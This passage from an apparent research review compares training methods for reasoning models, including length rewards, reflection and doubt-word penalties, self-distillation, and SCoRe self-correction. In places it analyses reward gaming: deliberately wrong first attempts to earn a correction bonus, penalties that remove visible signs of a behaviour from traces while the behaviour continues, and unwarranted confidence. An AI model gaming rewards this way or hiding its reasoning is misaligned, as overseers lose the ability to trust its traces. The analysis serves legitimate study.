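He, Zhou and colleagues then designed CARE, a reward that favours short or long traces depending on which the model gets right more often. For each question, the model writes 16 outputs, which are sorted by length. If the shorter eight are right more often, the short reward applies to that question. If the longer eight are, the long reward applies, and if there is no difference, only correctness is rewarded.

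The next table gives average accuracy and length on four mathematics sets: AIME 2025, AIME 2026, MATH-500 and HMMT 2026, another competition.

| Model | Before training | Correctness reward only | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.1%, 11,586 tokens | 41.2%, 9,049 tokens | 43.8%, 8,154 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.7%, 11,078 tokens | 54.8%, 7,767 tokens | 57.4%, 6,907 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.9%, 11,200 tokens | 58.6%, 8,371 tokens | 59.6%, 7,707 tokens |

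This is one of the few experiments to measure the signal after training. The researchers compared accuracy between the shorter and longer halves of a model's answers to the same question. For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025 questions of medium difficulty, the gap was 56.2 points after training on correctness alone and 39.3 points after CARE. On AIME 2026, it was 25.0 and 18.8 points. The gap was smaller with CARE on most test sets, though not at every level of difficulty.

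CARE should weaken the link between length and correctness, because it rewards whichever length currently goes with right answers and stops when right and wrong answers no longer differ in length. The model gets more accurate by learning from this link, but a reader then has less reason to prefer the shorter of two answers.

The size of the change is uncertain. The gaps are absolute differences, so chance differences add to them instead of cancelling out. If each question had 32 answers, as in the main evaluation, and half were right, chance alone would produce a gap of about 14 points, and the AIME 2026 figures are not far above that. The researchers also compared CARE only with ordinary training and reported no gap for the models before training, so the figures don't show how much signal either method removed.

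Length penalties can also work without changing direction. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares several penalties on a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 model, using six test sets in mathematics, science and programming. Before training, the model averaged 42.3% accuracy and 9,988 tokens. A penalty on the length of the whole trace halved the length, with accuracy at 42.6%. Rewards and adaptive penalties for individual steps raised accuracy to 46.5% and cut the average length to 4,367 tokens. A static penalty on every step cut it to 2,930 tokens, but accuracy on AIME 2024 was 25.2%, compared with 34.0% under the adaptive version. These results don't show whether length still separated right answers from wrong ones.

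### Penalizing reflection words

Yu and colleagues used their list of reflection keywords in a training reward. A wrong answer earns 0. A right answer earns

reward = 1 − a × f(reflection) − (0.2 − a) × f(length)

The function f runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when an output's number of reflection tokens, or its total number of tokens, matches the average for correct answers. The weight a is 0.05 for outputs with up to 40 reflection tokens, 0.10 for 41 to 80, and 0.15 above that. A correct answer with average length and reflection gets a reward of 0.9, and no correct answer gets less than 0.8, so the model can never gain by giving up a correct answer to use fewer reflection tokens.

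The formula puts the heaviest weight on reflection in the outputs that reflect most. This is nearly the reverse of the paper's description of it as allowing more reasoning on complex problems.

Training raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled R1 model by 5.8 points across five mathematics sets and shortened its outputs by 53.1%. The 7-billion-parameter version gained 2.7 points, and its outputs became 35.0% shorter. Both models produced fewer reflection tokens after training. The researchers also trained the smaller model with parts of the reward removed.

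| Reward for the smaller model | Change in accuracy | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Both penalties, adaptive weights | +5.8 points | −53.1% |
| Both penalties, fixed equal weights | +5.5 points | −47.5% |
| Reflection penalty only | +5.6 points | −29.6% |
| Length penalty only | +1.4 points | −58.1% |

The reflection penalty looks much better than the length penalty here. But the comparison doesn't include a model trained on correctness alone, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the penalty and how much from training on 40,000 problems. The token limit may also explain some of the gain. Before training, the smaller model averaged over 12,000 tokens on AIME with a limit of 16,000, so many of its attempts were probably cut off, and shorter traces would have finished within the limit more often.

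The gains were also uneven. In a Llama model distilled from R1, average accuracy rose by 2.0 points, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 48.5% to 44.6%.

Before training, right answers to AIME problems contained fewer reflection tokens than wrong ones. Yu and colleagues don't report whether this was still true after training. The reward discourages reflection only in right answers, which might widen the difference, but if the model can't predict which answers will be right, it may learn to reflect less in all of them.

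### Training that removes written doubt

Suppressing the same words more strongly has lowered accuracy. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied a method in which a model acts as its own teacher. The student copy receives only the question, while the teacher copy also receives a correct solution. Training moves the student's probability for each next word towards the teacher's.

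A teacher model that already has the solution expresses little doubt in its reasoning. One study showed this with a distilled R1 model and 100 problems that the model usually got wrong. It counted how often ten doubt words appeared, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

| What the model saw besides the question | Accuracy | Tokens | Doubt words | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
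| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A correct solution without its trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer the model had written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| A correct solution with its trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The last column, calculated from the published averages, shows that doubt words became rarer even relative to length.

The researchers then trained the model on 800 of its own correct answers. When the model had written them without help, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 51.0%. When it had written them with the solution in view, accuracy fell to 20.2%, and on MATH-500 it fell from 92.2% to 65.5%. The two sets differed in how much doubt they expressed, but the answers written with the solution in view were also about a sixth as long and skipped the search for a method, so the model may have learned to write as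 if it already knew how to solve the problem.

The same thing happened when the teacher corrected the student's own attempts during training. When the teacher's prompt included a full solution, the model lost about 40% of its accuracy on AIME 2024 and about 15% on AMC 2023. Ordinary training on right answers raised AIME accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0%, and doubt words became somewhat more common. But in Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, ordinary training made doubt words rarer while accuracy stayed about the same, so some of that model's doubt words seem to have been unnecessary.

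### A direct penalty on doubt words

Kim and colleagues penalized the ten doubt words to separate the effect of doubt from everything else that self-distillation changes. They used ordinary training on right answers, but lowered the advantage of any doubt word to −0.5 if it was higher. The advantage is the number that determines whether training makes a token more or less likely. In the earlier example of 16 outputs with 4 right, a "wait" would normally have an advantage of +1.73 in a right output and −0.58 in a wrong one. With the penalty, these become −0.5 and −0.58, so training discourages a "wait" that helped correct the answer almost as strongly as one that didn't help.

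The model's answers became shorter and less accurate, though less so than under self-distillation. This is the best evidence that training a model not to use doubt words can cause the loss of accuracy. The evidence would be stronger with a control that penalized equally common words unrelated to doubt, since penalizing any ten frequent words might disrupt a model.

Yu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model to use many of the same words less often, and its accuracy rose. The experiments differ in several ways, but the form of the penalty is a likely reason for the opposite results. Yu and colleagues' reward rises from 0 to at least 0.8 when a "wait" turns a wrong answer into a right one, whereas under the direct penalty a "wait" never produces a net gain in reward.

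In the study where they blocked doubt words, Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned five models, each on 800 of its own correct traces written under an instruction not to express doubt. All five got worse on AIME 2024. A distilled R1 with 32 billion parameters fell from 24 of the 30 problems correct (80.0%) to 13 (43.3%). These five models had no controls trained on 800 ordinary traces, but the 7-billion-parameter model changed little after such training, which suggests that fine-tuning alone doesn't explain losses this large.

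A developer could easily miss the damage from self-distillation because scores on the training questions can still be high. When Kim and colleagues used 128 or fewer training questions, the models quickly scored well on those questions with answers up to eight times shorter. But on AIME 2024 and MATH-500, the models trained on the fewest questions lost the most accuracy. Self-distillation had done well in earlier work on chemistry, where the 2,400 questions fell into six main types and the test used the same types. Writing out doubts may do little to help a model with types of problem it has seen many times, but help more with new types.

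None of these experiments tested whether the remaining doubt words still predicted wrong answers. The researchers warn that this kind of training could lead a model to give wrong answers with unwarranted confidence. More generally, penalizing signs of a behaviour in a trace can remove those signs while the behaviour continues.

### Backtracking without a reward for it

Backtracking can also increase when training doesn't reward it. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to find the best explanation for a set of facts. The reward averaged three scores: whether the answer is right, how many of the given facts the trace accounts for, and whether its reasoning goes from the facts to the explanation. A language model assigns the second and third scores.

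They measured backtracking and expressions of uncertainty but left both out of the reward, reasoning that a model could easily raise either score with artificial self-corrections or excessive hedging. Both scores increased anyway. The table gives the results for a distilled R1 model, with accuracy averaged over eleven tasks not used in training and the other measures over ten.

| Measure | Before training | Correctness reward only | All three scores |
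|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46.8% | 50.6% | 54.1% |
| Backtracking, times per trace | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Uncertainty markers per trace | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.37 |
| Explanations explored (count per trace) | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.53 |
| Facts accounted for (rewarded) | 33.1% | 39.1% | 52.9% |

Salimi and colleagues didn't adjust the backtracking counts for trace length. A trace that has to account for more facts will probably be longer, so some of the extra backtracking may come from the extra text. They also didn't test whether traces with backtracking led to correct answers more often than traces without it, before or after training.

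The reward gives 0.67 to a wrong answer with full marks for its reasoning and 0.33 to a right answer with no marks for its reasoning. A model could therefore have learned to write well-organized traces for wrong answers. Accuracy rose on all eleven tasks in all four models, so any such effect was smaller than the benefits of training, at least in a training run of this size.

Accuracy can also rise without more reflection. When Yeo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on right answers alone, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but the words "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively" did not become noticeably more common.

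### Training a model to correct its answers

Before reasoning models became common, researchers usually studied self-correction by asking a model for a second attempt. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found that simple ways of teaching self-correction failed. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answer mathematics problems, told it there might be an error and asked it to correct any it found. They then fine-tuned it on two kinds of example: real cases where it had corrected itself, and wrong answers paired with right answers to the same problem. The last two columns show the percentage of all problems that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

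| Training examples | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Its own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers followed by right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right answers followed by right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

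In the last row, the second attempt never changed whether the answer was right. Comparisons of the two attempts showed that the trained models often made no edits. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse". A model can end with a right answer by fixing a bad first attempt or by making a good first attempt and repeating it. Both ways earn the same reward for a right answer, but the second way is easier to learn.

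Another problem was that the examples contained the old model's mistakes. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts but worse at correcting the new ones it wrote.

SCoRe uses reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, in two stages. The first stage rewards better second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the original model's, so that training doesn't improve only the first attempt. The second stage trains both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement from the first to the second.

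Suppose each right attempt earns 1 point, and the bonus adds 2 points for a change from wrong to right and subtracts 2 for the reverse. Two right attempts then earn 2 points, a successful correction earns 3, and changing a right answer to a wrong one earns −1. The bonus encourages self-correction, but it also encourages deliberately wrong first attempts. The usual penalty for drifting away from a reference model should limit this.

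SCoRe improved self-correction on mathematics by 15.6 points. Before this training, the model scored 11.2 points lower on its second attempts than on its first. Afterward, it scored about 4.4 points higher, so most of the improvement came from eliminating the drop between attempts.

The table also gives some evidence, which the paper doesn't discuss, about whether a change of answer predicts correctness. Among the untrained model's changes that affected correctness, only 4.6 out of 20.4, or 23%, ended in a right answer. After training on wrong answers paired with right ones, the figure was 5.4 out of 9.0, or 60%, so a change of answer went from a bad sign to a mildly good one. Both percentages would be lower if they included changes from one wrong answer to another.

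Later reasoning models correct themselves within a single trace, and developers train them mostly on the final answer. The collapse that SCoRe was meant to prevent may have reappeared in these models in a milder form. Kang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved first candidate answers far more than it improved later reflection. But a model can correct itself many times before it reaches its first candidate answer, so the improvement may include the kind of self-correction that Kumar and colleagues wanted from SCoRe.

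### Confidence with and without known answers

Stated confidence in the experiment by Damani and colleagues is the clearest case of a signal that remained predictive after training. Their combined reward made confidence a better predictor of right answers, but accuracy was about one point lower than with a reward for correctness alone.

They measured the signal before and after training, which the experiments on reflection and written doubt did not do. Their reward also differs from the others because it penalizes a confident wrong answer more than a hesitant one. A length bonus rewards length in every output, and Yu and colleagues' penalty ignores reflection in wrong answers. The result may not apply to words such as "wait", since the model states its confidence as a number after it has answered, and a number is much easier to score.

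Rewarding a model for its own certainty, as He, Zuo and colleagues did, has the opposite effect. The model gets the reward whether or not its answer is right, so it becomes certain of wrong answers as well as right ones.
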